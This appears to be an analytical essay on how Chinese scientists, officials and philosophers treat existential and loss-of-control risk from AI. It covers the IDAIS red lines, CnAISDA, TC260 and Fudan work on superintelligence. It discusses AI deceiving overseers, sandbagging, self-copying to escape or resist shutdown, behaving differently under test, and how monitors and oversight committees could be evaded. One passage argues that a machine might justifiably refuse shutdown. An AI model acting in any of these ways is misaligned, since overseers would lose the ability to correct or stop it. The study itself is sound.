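| London | 17–19 April 2026 | AI-enabled attacks are a warning of later risks, including "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems" |

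The scientists at Ditchley asked governments to register powerful models and to be able to shut down a dangerous system along with all its copies. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The Chinese version of their statement uses *shengcunxing fengxian* for "existential risk", which Yao and Zhang later used for a much wider range of problems. The Chinese wording is also slightly stronger, because the signatories believed that AI will (*jiang* 将) pose such a risk, rather than that it "may pose" one, as in the English.

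The Beijing meeting produced the most specific proposals. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
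- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The five red lines cover much of the imported argument in different terms. The first would block an intelligence explosion, the second is a response to instrumental convergence, and the last addresses a machine that behaves well only while people are watching. But a reader can accept all five without having heard of Bostrom or deciding whether machines can be conscious.

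The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a system that could copy itself would break the rule even if it never did so. The line on power forbids only conduct, and someone has to decide how much power is "undue". The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, and they wanted reliable tests in place before there was a serious chance of a system crossing any of the lines.

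Two years later, the London statement described AI systems that could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The statement appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Its signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought some damage was already likely because preparations had lagged.

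The London statement does not contain the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence". Each dialogue had its own theme, and London's was attacks by people using AI, so the omission does not mean that the scientists had stopped worrying about existential risks. But this theme moved the discussion away from the philosophers' question of what a machine might pursue by itself.

### Who signed

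IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the signatories of the first four statements. Of these, 25 worked in mainland China. Sorted by the posts they held, they divide like this:

| Field | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and AI, in universities or industry | 18 | Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi |
| Public policy and international relations | 2 | Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi |
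| State research institute for the telecoms industry | 2 | Wei Kai, Hu Naying |
| Diplomacy | 1 | Fu Ying |
| Investment | 1 | Tian Suning |
| AI safety organisation | 1 | Brian Tse |
| Philosophy or ethics | 0 | |

Zeng comes closest to being an exception, since he directs a research centre for AI ethics, but he is a computer scientist. Philosophers at Fudan wrote reports on superintelligence in 2026, but the university's two signatories at Shanghai were Gao, who studies international relations, and Pan Xudong, a computer scientist. One philosopher signed in Beijing, Toby Ord of Oxford, whose book *The Precipice* had appeared in Chinese.

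The organisers wanted people with technical authority. Gardels, who edits the Berggruen Institute's magazine, compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He thinks only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can counter the companies and governments racing to build it. However, Pugwash grew out of a manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Not all the dialogues' signatories were disinterested, either, since they included the heads of Chinese AI companies and a researcher at Anthropic.

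Philosophers might have helped with the wording of the Beijing statement, which uses "catastrophic" and "existential" without defining either. It also uses "unduly," the kind of word that ethicists and political philosophers try to clarify. But a longer and more precise statement might have attracted fewer signatures.

Zeng did draw on some Chinese philosophy. In 2025 he endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal, and commented that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI". The phrase comes from Wang Yangming, who held that people who really know what is right will do it. Applied to governments, it describes what the dialogues lacked, since nobody was bound to act on the statements.

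### Concordia AI as translator and convener

Brian Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, is based in Beijing and explains Chinese work on AI safety to foreign audiences and foreign work to Chinese audiences. It published a collection of Chinese experts' views in English, including a March 2024 interview in which Zeng said that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led.

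At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Concordia AI argued for international red lines and cited the Beijing dialogue of two months earlier. It reasoned from the precautionary principle that people should act before they have proof when the stakes are very high and the future is very uncertain. This argument, like Li Shuai's wager about the AI threat, leaves open which possible disasters deserve precautions.

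Concordia also reports on Chinese events for foreign readers. According to its *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who had briefed China's Politburo that April, warned that self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control. He was describing an intelligence explosion, whether or not he used the term. Such reports show that prominent people in China hold these views, but not how many do, because an organisation that works on safety pays most attention to people who worry about it.

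### The China AI Safety and Development Association

After Bletchley, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described the association on 6 February, and CnAISDA held a side event at the summit on 11 February. Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance (I-AIIG), which helped organise that event, also dates the official launch to February. The June date in some accounts probably comes from Singer and colleagues' study, which appeared on 16 June.

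CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua, was asked in Paris why China had no single institute. She replied that the network had government support and that its form allowed everyone to join in, according to her centre's Chinese account, *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025). Singer and colleagues add that a network saves the government from choosing one winner among rival institutions. In 2025 they found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff or budget, or that it would test Chinese models itself, though some of its members already tested them.

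The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris clearly drew on the dialogues. At Venice the scientists had called for "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and for "early-warning thresholds" that would trigger stricter testing. Five months later CnAISDA asked for scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and for "early warning thresholds" to flag AI systems that might endanger people on a catastrophic or existential scale. Fu, Yao, Xue and Zeng had all signed the Venice statement, so they could have brought its wording to the CnAISDA document.

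Singer and colleagues profile the same four people as the notable figures behind CnAISDA. None of the four is a philosopher. If philosophers influenced the document, they did so indirectly, through the concept of existential risk that Bostrom had defined more than twenty years earlier.

### How "loss of control" became official language

The concept also appears in the Chinese text of the CnAISDA document, as "catastrophic or existential risks" (*zainanxing huo shengcunxing fengxian* 灾难性或生存性风险). But senior leaders usually talk about control. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control. In the Chinese text printed by People's Daily (2026), he also asked how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think, a question philosophers in China had been asking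 for years.

"Loss of control" (*shikong*) was easy to adopt because officials already used its opposite. Fu pointed out in Paris that the 2017 national AI plan had called for safe and controllable (*kekong* 可控) AI. An official can therefore warn about loss of control without introducing a foreign theory or predicting a superintelligence. The phrase doesn't specify who should be in control, so it treats a system that obeys a single company or ministry as controlled, though people outside that organization may not be reassured.

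Technical documents contain more of the imported argument. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, published a new version of its AI safety framework. MIRI quotes a passage on "recursive self-improvement" about whether the speed and direction of progress might "exceed human anticipation and control". The framework also discusses deception, resistance to shutdown and "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. These are specific versions of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared, and by 2026 the committee could cite industry reports of them as well as theory.

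Official documents took up the argument's mechanism more than its conclusion. They mentioned self-improvement, deception and loss of control, but mostly left "extinction" and "superintelligence" to individual scientists. In April 2026, Xue and Zeng joined a public meeting on existential risk at the US Capitol by video, where Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. That same month, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a joint initiative on AI governance. China Daily reported that it called for AI to remain "under human control", but the risks it listed included algorithm abuse, false information and privacy leaks. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) names only technical fields among those the societies represent.

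### Are the statements meant for foreign ears?

Some evidence suggests that Chinese warnings about extreme risk are mainly for foreigners. CnAISDA's website was only in English when Singer and colleagues studied it. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name and after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. A party document of July 2024 did call for a system to supervise AI safety, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, not loss of control.

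Chinese-language sources nevertheless show that some people in China also give these warnings to domestic audiences, which rules out the strongest version of the suspicion. Liu Yuqing and colleagues published their warning for other Chinese engineers in 2021, two years before the first dialogue. The Chinese version of the Ditchley statement is no milder than the English, and Tsinghua posted the whole London statement in Chinese on its website. An official from Jiangsu province, writing in *People's Daily*, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

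The best evidence comes from material addressed to audiences that have little to do with diplomacy. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary includes a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese companies use TC260's documents in designing their products. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a set of domestic safety commitments.

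But a government can be sincerely worried and still do little. Statements in Chinese show that the concern exists within China, but they don't show that it outweighs economic growth. Stronger evidence would be a decision that sacrificed something for safety, such as a regulator delaying an important Chinese model because it had failed a test for deception. Singer and colleagues had found no comparable decision by mid-2025.

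### Dong Ting on the contest to define risk

A more fundamental criticism came from Fu Ying's own centre at Tsinghua. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, starts by noting that experts at one conference after another agree that AI may threaten human survival, and then their countries go back to competing. Dong asks why, if the threat is really existential, even survival can't unite people.

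Dong's answer is that defining AI risk has itself become a form of competition:

1. Nuclear weapons have dangers that people can measure, such as blast and radiation. Nobody can prove to everyone what the greatest danger from AI is.
2. Each government, company and profession can therefore promote the definition that suits it. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from advanced models makes Silicon Valley's companies look indispensable, while Europe's emphasis on ethics favours its experience as a regulator.
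3. The usual order is then reversed. "We construct risk narratives first, then deduce technical threats."
4. Whoever gets their definition accepted as scientific consensus gains power over markets, technology and other countries.

Dong applies this to China as well, citing its slogan that AI safety is a "global public good". But Bengio, Russell and other Western scientists had signed a statement containing those words at Ditchley in 2023. Dong's account of the United States was also out of date. By February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, was telling the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Dong could reply that anyone can use a slogan, whoever wrote it, and that dismissing a risk can also serve a country's interests.

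Does any of this bear on whether the risk is real? It affects how much we should trust a warning, which is a different question. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. A company that profits from the warning would issue it with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 80% if it weren't. After hearing the warning, we should put the chance at:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%

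Now suppose the warning comes from a scientist who has nothing to gain and would have only a 20% chance of issuing it if the danger weren't real. The same calculation gives a 33% chance that the danger is real. So discovering a motive can make a warning almost useless as evidence, but it doesn't push the chance of danger below the initial 10%.

Deducing threats from a story is not necessarily a mistake either. Long before anyone could look for deception in a real system, Bostrom described machines that behave well until they are strong enough to rebel. Researchers later looked for such deception, and the signatories at Shanghai pointed to several cases. Theories are normally tested this way. Dong's point is stronger when applied to the choice of tests. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, required safety assessments focused mainly on politically sensitive content. A laboratory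 that tests only for such content will not find out whether its model resists being switched off.

Dong does not deny the danger. The 2025 essay says that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality" and recommends technical research and practical safeguards whatever definition people prefer. Dong (2026) goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling the cyber, biological and chemical risks of advanced models genuine. The article reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests. Dong still argues that American safety terms also serve as industrial policy, because the words for a real risk can be used to justify excluding a competitor.

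### Brian Wong on shared danger

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, is more hopeful about cooperation. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), he defines existential risk much as Bostrom does, including the permanent loss of humanity's potential, a part of the definition that both early Chinese translators got wrong. He illustrates misalignment with a chatbot that is rewarded when a device detects signs of happiness in its user, and so learns to tell people what they want to hear. Philosophers can disagree about whether this is the wrong kind of happiness or just too brief, but Wong argues that every account of alignment rules out a machine that threatens the survival of the species.

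He concludes that China and the United States share an interest in preventing such machines, and proposes three forms of cooperation. A joint committee of officials and experts would maintain a list of warning signs, such as power-seeking. The two governments would track dangerous AI agents built by terrorists or other third parties. Universities in the two countries would study existential risk together.

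Wong exaggerates the agreement when he calls it nearly unanimous that such machines will appear if alignment fails. Yuan and Li Shuai, for example, argued that machines lack what they would need to threaten humanity. This matters because a danger gives a state a reason to cooperate only if the state believes in it. Take the earlier arms race, in which a state gets 4 from building a dangerous AI alone and 3 if both sides hold back. Let *p* be the probability that building it causes a catastrophe, and value the catastrophe at −100. If its rival holds back, the state can expect this from building:

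4(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 4 − 104*p*

That is less than 3 only when *p* is above about 1%. Wong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. A government that accepted even the 10% figure would hold back, while one that put the risk at 0.5% would build the machine. Disagreement about the odds is therefore enough to explain Dong's puzzle, even if nobody is using the risk to gain power.

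Wong's second proposal is the easiest to carry out, because neither government has to restrain its own companies to stop terrorists. For the same reason, it does the least about a superintelligence that one of the two countries builds. The London scientists also chose terrorists as the common enemy.

The first proposal brings Wong close to Dong's later position. In 2025 Dong thought a single framework for AI risk was neither achievable nor necessary, but by 2026 Dong wanted rival states to agree on how to test the most capable systems. Dong argues that Cold War arms control worked through inspection and did not require trust first. Independent testers could examine a model before its release, and cryptography could prove what it had done without revealing how it was built. Two governments can use such tests even if they disagree about the risk of extinction. Dong acknowledges that a model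 may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Jiang Xiaoyuan had raised a similar possibility nine years earlier with his example of a machine that fails the Turing test on purpose.

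## Chinese philosophers on superintelligence as a catastrophic risk

Philosophers were almost absent from the dialogues and policy papers, but in 2025 a group at Fudan University began to treat superintelligence as a philosophical subject in its own right. Its leader, Yang Qingfeng, had previously written about technology and memory. In *ASI*, a report his team released at the Shanghai Forum in April, Yang (2025) argued that people were wrong to keep seeing superintelligence as merely imaginary. The report is subtitled *Minority Report* because Yang thought few people yet agreed with him. He named three dangers: a machine might copy itself to escape being shut down, its own logic might lead it to exceed the limits people had set, or it might become self-aware and cause civilisation to collapse.

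Yang developed the argument in a paper on catastrophic risk that September and in an article for *Social Sciences in China* later that year. A monograph and two more Fudan reports followed in 2026. Yang and colleagues note that over 130,000 people had signed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence by scientists and others by February 2026. The signatures show that many people were worried, but not that superintelligence was close.

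### A break in the development of AI

In the *Social Sciences in China* article, Yang starts with a picture that he rejects. AI climbs a ladder from programmable computers through machine learning to models that follow instructions, and superintelligence is simply the top. Google DeepMind's scale, which runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (superhuman), encourages the same picture. Yang compares the real history to a rock that has cracks running through it but has not yet split apart. He finds three cracks:

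- **Technical.** AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent.
- **Philosophical.** The agent becomes a knower, with knowledge that did not come from human experience.
- **Ontological.** A new kind of being appears and changes how humans exist.

His main evidence for the technical crack is RT-2, a Google DeepMind system that controls a robot. Its engineers trained a model on images and text from the internet and on records of robot movements. The robot could then do things that were not in the robot data, such as working out which object could be a makeshift hammer. Yang thinks abilities like this give a machine some degree of subjecthood. But the engineers got them by adding data to existing methods, which is what progress on a ladder would look like. Finding a substitute for a hammer also shows skill at choosing the means to an end that was still chosen by the person who gave the command.

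Yang has a better case for the philosophical crack. He expects machines to learn directly from their surroundings, and perhaps from other species, instead of from what people have written. AlphaGo Zero is a small example, since it learned Go by playing against itself without studying any human games.

The argument for catastrophic risk doesn't need a break of this kind, because a gradual increase can produce an abrupt change, as it did in Fermi's reactor. A break would matter more for how people prepare. Safety methods that work now may work later with some adjustment if superintelligence is a further stage of today's AI, but they may fail without warning if it is a new kind of thing. Yang doesn't say how anyone would recognise the break in advance, and he describes the article as speculation about future possibilities, not a proof that superintelligence is feasible.

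Yang draws the alarming conclusion that although people give ordinary AI conditional trust, they may be able to offer a superintelligence only unconditional trust. He compares this to the trust in God of Abraham, who was prepared to kill his son because God told him to. Yang may mean this as a description of how helpless people would be, but as advice it would remove every safeguard he proposes elsewhere.

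### Danger without malice

Xi'an Jiaotong University Press published Yang's monograph, *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses*, in 2026. According to CGAIG, Yang argues that the greatest threat from superintelligence "is not malevolence but autonomous logic". Even if engineers have aligned the machine's values, it could carry out human goals without limit and cause a "civilizational reset". In his article, Yang compares a reset to restarting a computer, which clears faults and lets updates take effect, though a restart also closes the programs that were running.

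A simple formula shows how a goal that people share can become ruinous. Let *x* be how hard a machine works at preventing disease, and suppose that the overall benefit to people, after subtracting what they lose in money and freedom, is:

10*x* − *x*²

The benefit to people peaks at 25 when *x* = 5. It falls to zero at *x* = 10 and to −200 at *x* = 20, when the machine perhaps keeps everyone in sealed rooms. A machine whose goal is to maximize *x* does what its makers want until *x* reaches 5. Its goal stays the same after that, but each further increase in *x* makes people worse off.

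This is close to Bostrom's paperclip machine, except that people actually want the goal. Yang is right that alignment isn't enough if "aligned" only means having the goal people gave the machine. But if it means having all the values people care about, including when to stop, a machine that went on to 20 was never aligned. Yang's warning is still useful, because engineers can test whether a system pursues a stated goal much more easily than whether it would stop at the right point.

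Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, reaches a similar conclusion from the view of AI that Yang rejects. Xie, a management scholar at Zhejiang University of Technology, thinks AI is a tool in the same sense as a stone axe. In Weber's terms, it has instrumental rationality but not value rationality. Xie concludes that AI can never replace people, but that people could destroy themselves by misusing it. This argument does not require AI to be superintelligent or to have a mind.

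Xie's reason for discounting the machine's own actions is weaker. An automated system has sensors, a control centre and actuators that move things. Xie says a language model belongs to the control centre and can't directly affect the real world. RT-2 is a counterexample, because its engineers built a language model into the controls of a robot arm. Yang's term "autonomous logic" also describes a tool that can't judge ends but can act on the world without a person directing each step.

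### Can the weak control the strong?

In his September 2025 paper, Yang reviewed four technical responses to catastrophic risk:

- **Scientist AI**, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Yang reports that people often consider it too idealistic.
- **Superalignment**, which he thinks has a solid logical basis because alignment is a widely favoured way to manage weaker AI.
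- **Synthetic data**, which developers would feed to large models to cause model collapse and so slow the arrival of superintelligence.
- **Distillation**, in which engineers would train on selected or simplified data to weaken a superintelligence.

The last two methods would improve safety only if developers chose to damage their own products. A company that wanted superintelligence would keep its data clean and not weaken its model, so these methods need the same enforcement as a ban.

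Yang objects that superalignment involves a paradox, "the weak defeating the strong", because people would have to control something better than they are at planning, persuasion and finding loopholes. This is a serious difficulty but not a contradiction, since weaker supervisors can control a stronger worker wherever checking is easier than doing. For example, few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does.

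In 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team trained GPT-4 on examples labelled by GPT-2, a much weaker model. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-2, though usually worse than it could with correct labels. So a strong model can sometimes learn the intended task from a weaker model's flawed labels. But GPT-4 was not trying to deceive GPT-2. A plan for running an economy is also much harder to check than a multiplication, because it may have harmful side effects that no supervisor thought of. Yang's paradox is most convincing where a machine has a reason to mislead people and they can't check its work.

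### Treating humans as ends

Yang's own proposal is that a superintelligence should treat "humans as ends" as its supreme principle and turn itself off when people order it to. He observes in his 2025 article that it makes no sense to switch off a hammer, and that nobody owes a discarded tool an explanation. A superintelligence, however, might respond to the order by freezing in fear, copying itself to survive elsewhere, or talking people out of the decision.

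The phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Yang distinguishes it from the more common slogan of "human-centred" AI, which he associates with the assumption that humans stand at the centre of everything. He compares the machine's obedience to human self-sacrifice and thinks his proposal is better than Zhao's Gödel bomb, a self-destruct device. His proposal does have one clear advantage over the bomb, since a machine whose goal is to comply has no reason to look for a way round the safeguard.

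Yang describes what a well-aligned machine would do when told to shut down, but not how to build one or who would give it this principle. If engineers could make a superintelligence hold any principle as supreme, they would already have solved most of the alignment problem. They could also have chosen a different principle, such as "never harm anyone".

The principle doesn't always lead to obedience either. Suppose a superintelligence runs the ventilators for 200 patients, and a frightened official orders it to shut down at once. A machine that treated the patients as ends might refuse until someone had connected them to another system. That would probably be the right decision, but the same machine could also refuse a shutdown order for bad reasons that sound good. To make shutdown reliable, engineers would need to add a separate rule requiring obedience and specify who may give the order.

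Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* offers a more precise reason for a machine to accept shutdown, which is that it should be unsure what people want. Suppose it is considering a plan that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it lets people decide, and they know which case they are in, they will allow the good plan and stop the bad one:

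0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by leaving the switch alone, unless it becomes certain that its plan is good or thinks that people judge badly. The calculation also works only for a machine that already cares about the value to people. Russell's version therefore presupposes part of alignment too, though it at least gives engineers a goal.

Kant's rule creates a further problem for Yang's proposal because it protects every rational being, not only humans. Yang and colleagues say that a superintelligence may have first-person experience and an interest in preserving itself. If it does, requiring it to die whenever people tell it to uses it merely as a means. Yang could deny that it is a person, but then "self-sacrifice" is the wrong word for what it does. Zhai and Peng thought that a machine with a mind would deserve human rights, so they would have had to reject Yang's proposal.

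### Spherical risk

In their report for the World AI Conference in July 2026, Yang and colleagues look beyond shutdown to the whole relationship between people and machines. They criticise the usual way of managing risk, which is to identify a danger, estimate its likelihood and severity, and then set rules. They think this fails when the danger comes from the relationship itself, and they call such a danger a "spherical risk".

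The name comes from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people always live inside shared spaces that shape who they become. A "bubble" is an intimate space, such as the one a mother and child share. A "globe" is a large collective one, such as a nation or a religious community. "Foam" is modern society, in which many small bubbles touch but remain separate.

The Fudan paper applies this to the American man who died after becoming attached to Google's Gemini. In the paper's account, he and the chatbot formed a distorted bubble. Gemini took the place of a partner or relative, though it had no consciousness and couldn't take on a partner's responsibilities, and it cut him off from people who might have helped. The paper treats his death as more than a malfunction or a personal psychological problem, because months of conversation had changed how he thought and felt.

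This is a good description of how such harm develops, but it doesn't support Yang and colleagues' claim that the risk is incalculable. Addiction also grows gradually and changes what a person wants, yet epidemiologists measure how common it is and which treatments reduce it. Researchers could follow heavy chatbot users and count how many withdraw from their families. The case also involves a system far less capable than a superintelligence, so spherical risk can't be unique to superintelligence.

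Sun and Wang's idea of reverse value alignment adds more to the argument about catastrophic risk when it is applied globally. A whole society could go through it if people formed their judgments in conversation with AI. No single event would mark the change, so a regulator looking for accidents could miss it.

Yang and colleagues approach gradual risks through a story in the *Han Feizi*, a classic of political thought from the third century BC. The physician Bian Que tells Duke Huan of Cai that he has a disease in his skin. The duke feels fine and ignores him. Ten days later the disease is in his muscles, and ten days after that in his stomach. At the next visit Bian Que sees him and runs away, because the disease has reached the marrow and can't be treated. Yang and colleagues assign a remedy to each stage: ethical guidelines for the skin, compulsory regulation for the muscles, stricter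 institutions for the stomach and the law for the marrow.

The last pairing misses the point of the story, since no treatment works at that stage. The story better supports acting before anyone feels ill, which is also Yudkowsky's argument for solving alignment in advance. However, Bian Que had ten days between visits, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that much time.

### From social contract to intelligent contract

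An earlier report, from April 2026, contained the group's answer to how people should live inside these shared spaces. As the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026) summarises it, society should move "from the social contract to the intelligent contract", an agreement between humans and machines that both sides can always renegotiate as equals.

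Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contract. States form a negative contract when scarcity and danger force them to cooperate, and a state that becomes strong enough may leave it. Parties join a positive contract because it helps them live well. Yang and colleagues also warn against a bad bargain, like Faust's with the devil, in which people give up independent judgment in return for productivity and an excuse to avoid responsibility.

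The intelligent contracts proposed in the Fudan paper are agreements that people can interpret and revise, unlike "smart contracts", the self-executing programs used with blockchains. A smart contract might pay out on an insurance policy as soon as a data feed reports an earthquake, but it can't tell whether the report is true. Under the paper's proposal, people could also blame a machine for breaking an intelligent contract, along with the machine's owners, developers and operators. Including them is important because a company would prefer the public to blame only its machine.

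They propose an "Ethicist AI" to look after the contract, as a counterpart to Bengio's Scientist AI. It would map people's moral judgments without imposing a single standard. If people from many cultures rate theft, their answers may form one cluster, which suggests some consensus. Answers about abortion may form two, and the contract should then leave room for both. The Ethicist AI would call new negotiations when the contract no longer works, but would not rewrite the terms itself.

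### A locked door and four truth values

The most technical part of the report concerns what a machine should do when its rules conflict. Yang and colleagues give the example of a machine that must break down a door to rescue someone but must also respect property. Call the statement "the machine should break the door" P. Ordinary logic handles such a conflict badly:

1. One rule makes P true.
2. So "P, or the machine should burn down the house" is true as well, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
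3. Another rule makes P false.
4. That leaves only the other part, so the machine should burn down the house.

Logicians call this explosion, since a single contradiction lets you prove anything. Four-valued logic prevents it by adding two values to true and false.

| Value | What the rules imply about breaking the door |
|---|---|
| True | They require it |
| False | They forbid it |
| Both | One rule requires it and another forbids it |
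| Neither | No rule covers it |

The fourth step fails if P has the value "both". P is then false but also true, so its falsehood no longer forces us to accept the other part.

Now suppose a rescue robot hears a woman calling for help behind a locked door. In the Fudan design, the following happens:

1. A monitoring program measures how badly the robot's model predicts each piece of the incoming data, compared with an ideal reference model. The differences might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. The authors' sample program sets the threshold at 0.5, so it raises an alarm.
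2. A second program finds the conflict and tries to show that the two rules are really equivalent at a higher level.
3. If it can't, it marks the conflict "both" and suspends the robot's decision.
4. A small language model explains the problem in plain language to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.
5. The committee decides, say, that saving a life comes before protecting a door. Engineers add this as a new rule, and the next robot breaks the door at once.

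The fifth step is useful because the system learns from a human decision instead of inventing its own. But the woman behind the first door has to wait for a committee. While the decision is suspended, the door stays shut, so the system follows the property rule by default. A better design would choose a safe temporary action, which here would be to break the door and apologise later.

The alarm has a different weakness. It measures surprise rather than moral conflict, so it might react to an unusual accent and miss a familiar kind of cruelty. The program also keeps a running total of the differences. If each piece of data is 0.01 harder to predict than it should be, the total passes 0.5 after 51 pieces, even in a conversation about the weather. Engineers would also need to get the ideal reference model from somewhere, and if they had a model that was reliably right about ethical situations,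 they could use it to run the robot.

The paper proposes that the system catch more than 90% of potential conflicts and explain more than 95% of those well enough for the committee to decide. At exactly those rates, it would miss 1,000 of every 10,000 conflicts and explain 450 of the rest badly. That might be acceptable for door-breaking robots, but with a superintelligence, one missed conflict could be catastrophic. The system is most likely to miss the kind of conflict Yang fears most, in which a machine pursues an approved goal and detects no conflict. A superintelligence trying to mislead the committee could also write very clear explanations.

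### Why would a superintelligence keep its word?

In his 2025 article, Yang gave two reasons for expecting a positive contract: humans and machines have no essential need to harm each other, and both have developed further through their dealings. But like any symbiosis based on mutual advantage, such a contract would last only while machines still needed people, for example to supply electricity and chips.

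Yang and colleagues also argue that whenever the parties revise the contract, a person who lives on an "ecological reserve" and refuses all enhancement must have a vote equal to a superintelligence's. Otherwise the contract becomes a command by the strong. Commands depend on force, and since humans would have far less of it, the superintelligence would have no reason to obey.

This may show that an unequal contract would fail, but it doesn't follow that an equal one would succeed. A superintelligence that loses a vote is still stronger than the people who outvoted it. The rule also needs a way to count machines. If each copy of a program has a vote, a superintelligence can win any election by copying itself. If all its copies together have one vote and eight billion people have one each, it will lose whenever people agree with each other, and may see little reason to take part.

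The plan also has the same tension between equality and human control as Zeng's symbiosis. The human committee is supposed to make the final decision in every conflict, but the argument about votes gives the machine a reason to reject the committee's authority.

The philosophers they rely on saw the difficulty. Thomas Hobbes thought people need a social contract because even the weakest can kill the strongest, and that a contract needs a sovereign to enforce it. The report's glossary traces the positive contract to John Rawls, but Rawls assumed the parties have roughly similar powers, so that none can dominate the rest. David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently but would not be bound by justice toward them, and humans would be in their position relative to a superintelligence.

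Zhang Xiaoyu, a Chinese writer on technology and the history of civilisation, bases his "civilisation contract" on time instead of equality. A superintelligence that is stronger than humans may one day meet a successor that is stronger than itself. If it destroys its makers, it sets a precedent that its successor could follow, so it has a reason to treat humans well. We can write the condition for sparing them as:

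*q* × *r* × *V* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that a stronger successor appears, *r* is how much a good precedent improves the machine's chance of surviving that successor, *V* is the value the machine places on survival, and *c* is what it gives up by leaving humans alone. If *q* is 0.5, *r* is 0.1, *V* is 100 and *c* is 1, then *qrV* is 5, which is greater than *c*, so the machine spares humans.

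Zhang's contract improves on the Fudan one by giving the stronger party a selfish reason to keep it. But it depends heavily on *r*, which is zero if a successor ignores the precedent, and a successor has no obvious reason to care how its predecessor treated humans. If a superintelligence expects nothing to surpass it, *q* is zero. A superintelligence that designs its own successor would try to give the successor the same goals, as instrumental convergence predicts, and would then have little to fear from it.

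Neither contract solves alignment, since each works only if the machine already cares about agreements, precedents or people. Yang and colleagues at Fudan partly anticipate this objection. They admit that people might sign a contract with a superintelligence "only to discover that every line of the contract remains open to reinterpretation". They answer that a contract is valuable because the parties can revise it, and that the Ethicist AI exists to stop anyone from declaring the discussion over. That is a good answer to the worry that today's rules will become outdated, but it doesn't help if the superintelligence stops negotiating.

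Elsewhere, the same report treats alignment as the easier problem. A table sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation and lists value alignment, along with privacy, among those that engineers can solve and that are unlikely to cause a social crisis. This is hard to reconcile with Yang's monograph, which argues that alignment has inherent limits and that an aligned machine could still reset civilisation. The table may reflect the report's other purpose, since its stated ultimate aim in setting an ethical agenda is to make the country strong in science and technology.

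### Is superintelligence a sales pitch?

In the abstract of his 2026 article on ontological problems, Yang reports that some Chinese scholars dismiss the discussion of superintelligence, calling superintelligence a *xin huashu* (新话术) or a form of entertainment. *Huashu* is the patter that a salesperson learns, so the phrase means something like "a new sales pitch". The official English translation, "a new discursive trend", loses the insult.

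The charge has some force. A company that says it is about to build the most powerful technology in history attracts investors, even if it adds that the technology might kill everyone. Yang's evidence is also vulnerable to the charge, because it includes predictions by people who run companies that sell AI. To show that superintelligence had become a real problem, Yang cited Sam Altman's prediction that it would speed up science and increase prosperity. The 2026 report adds a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that general AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

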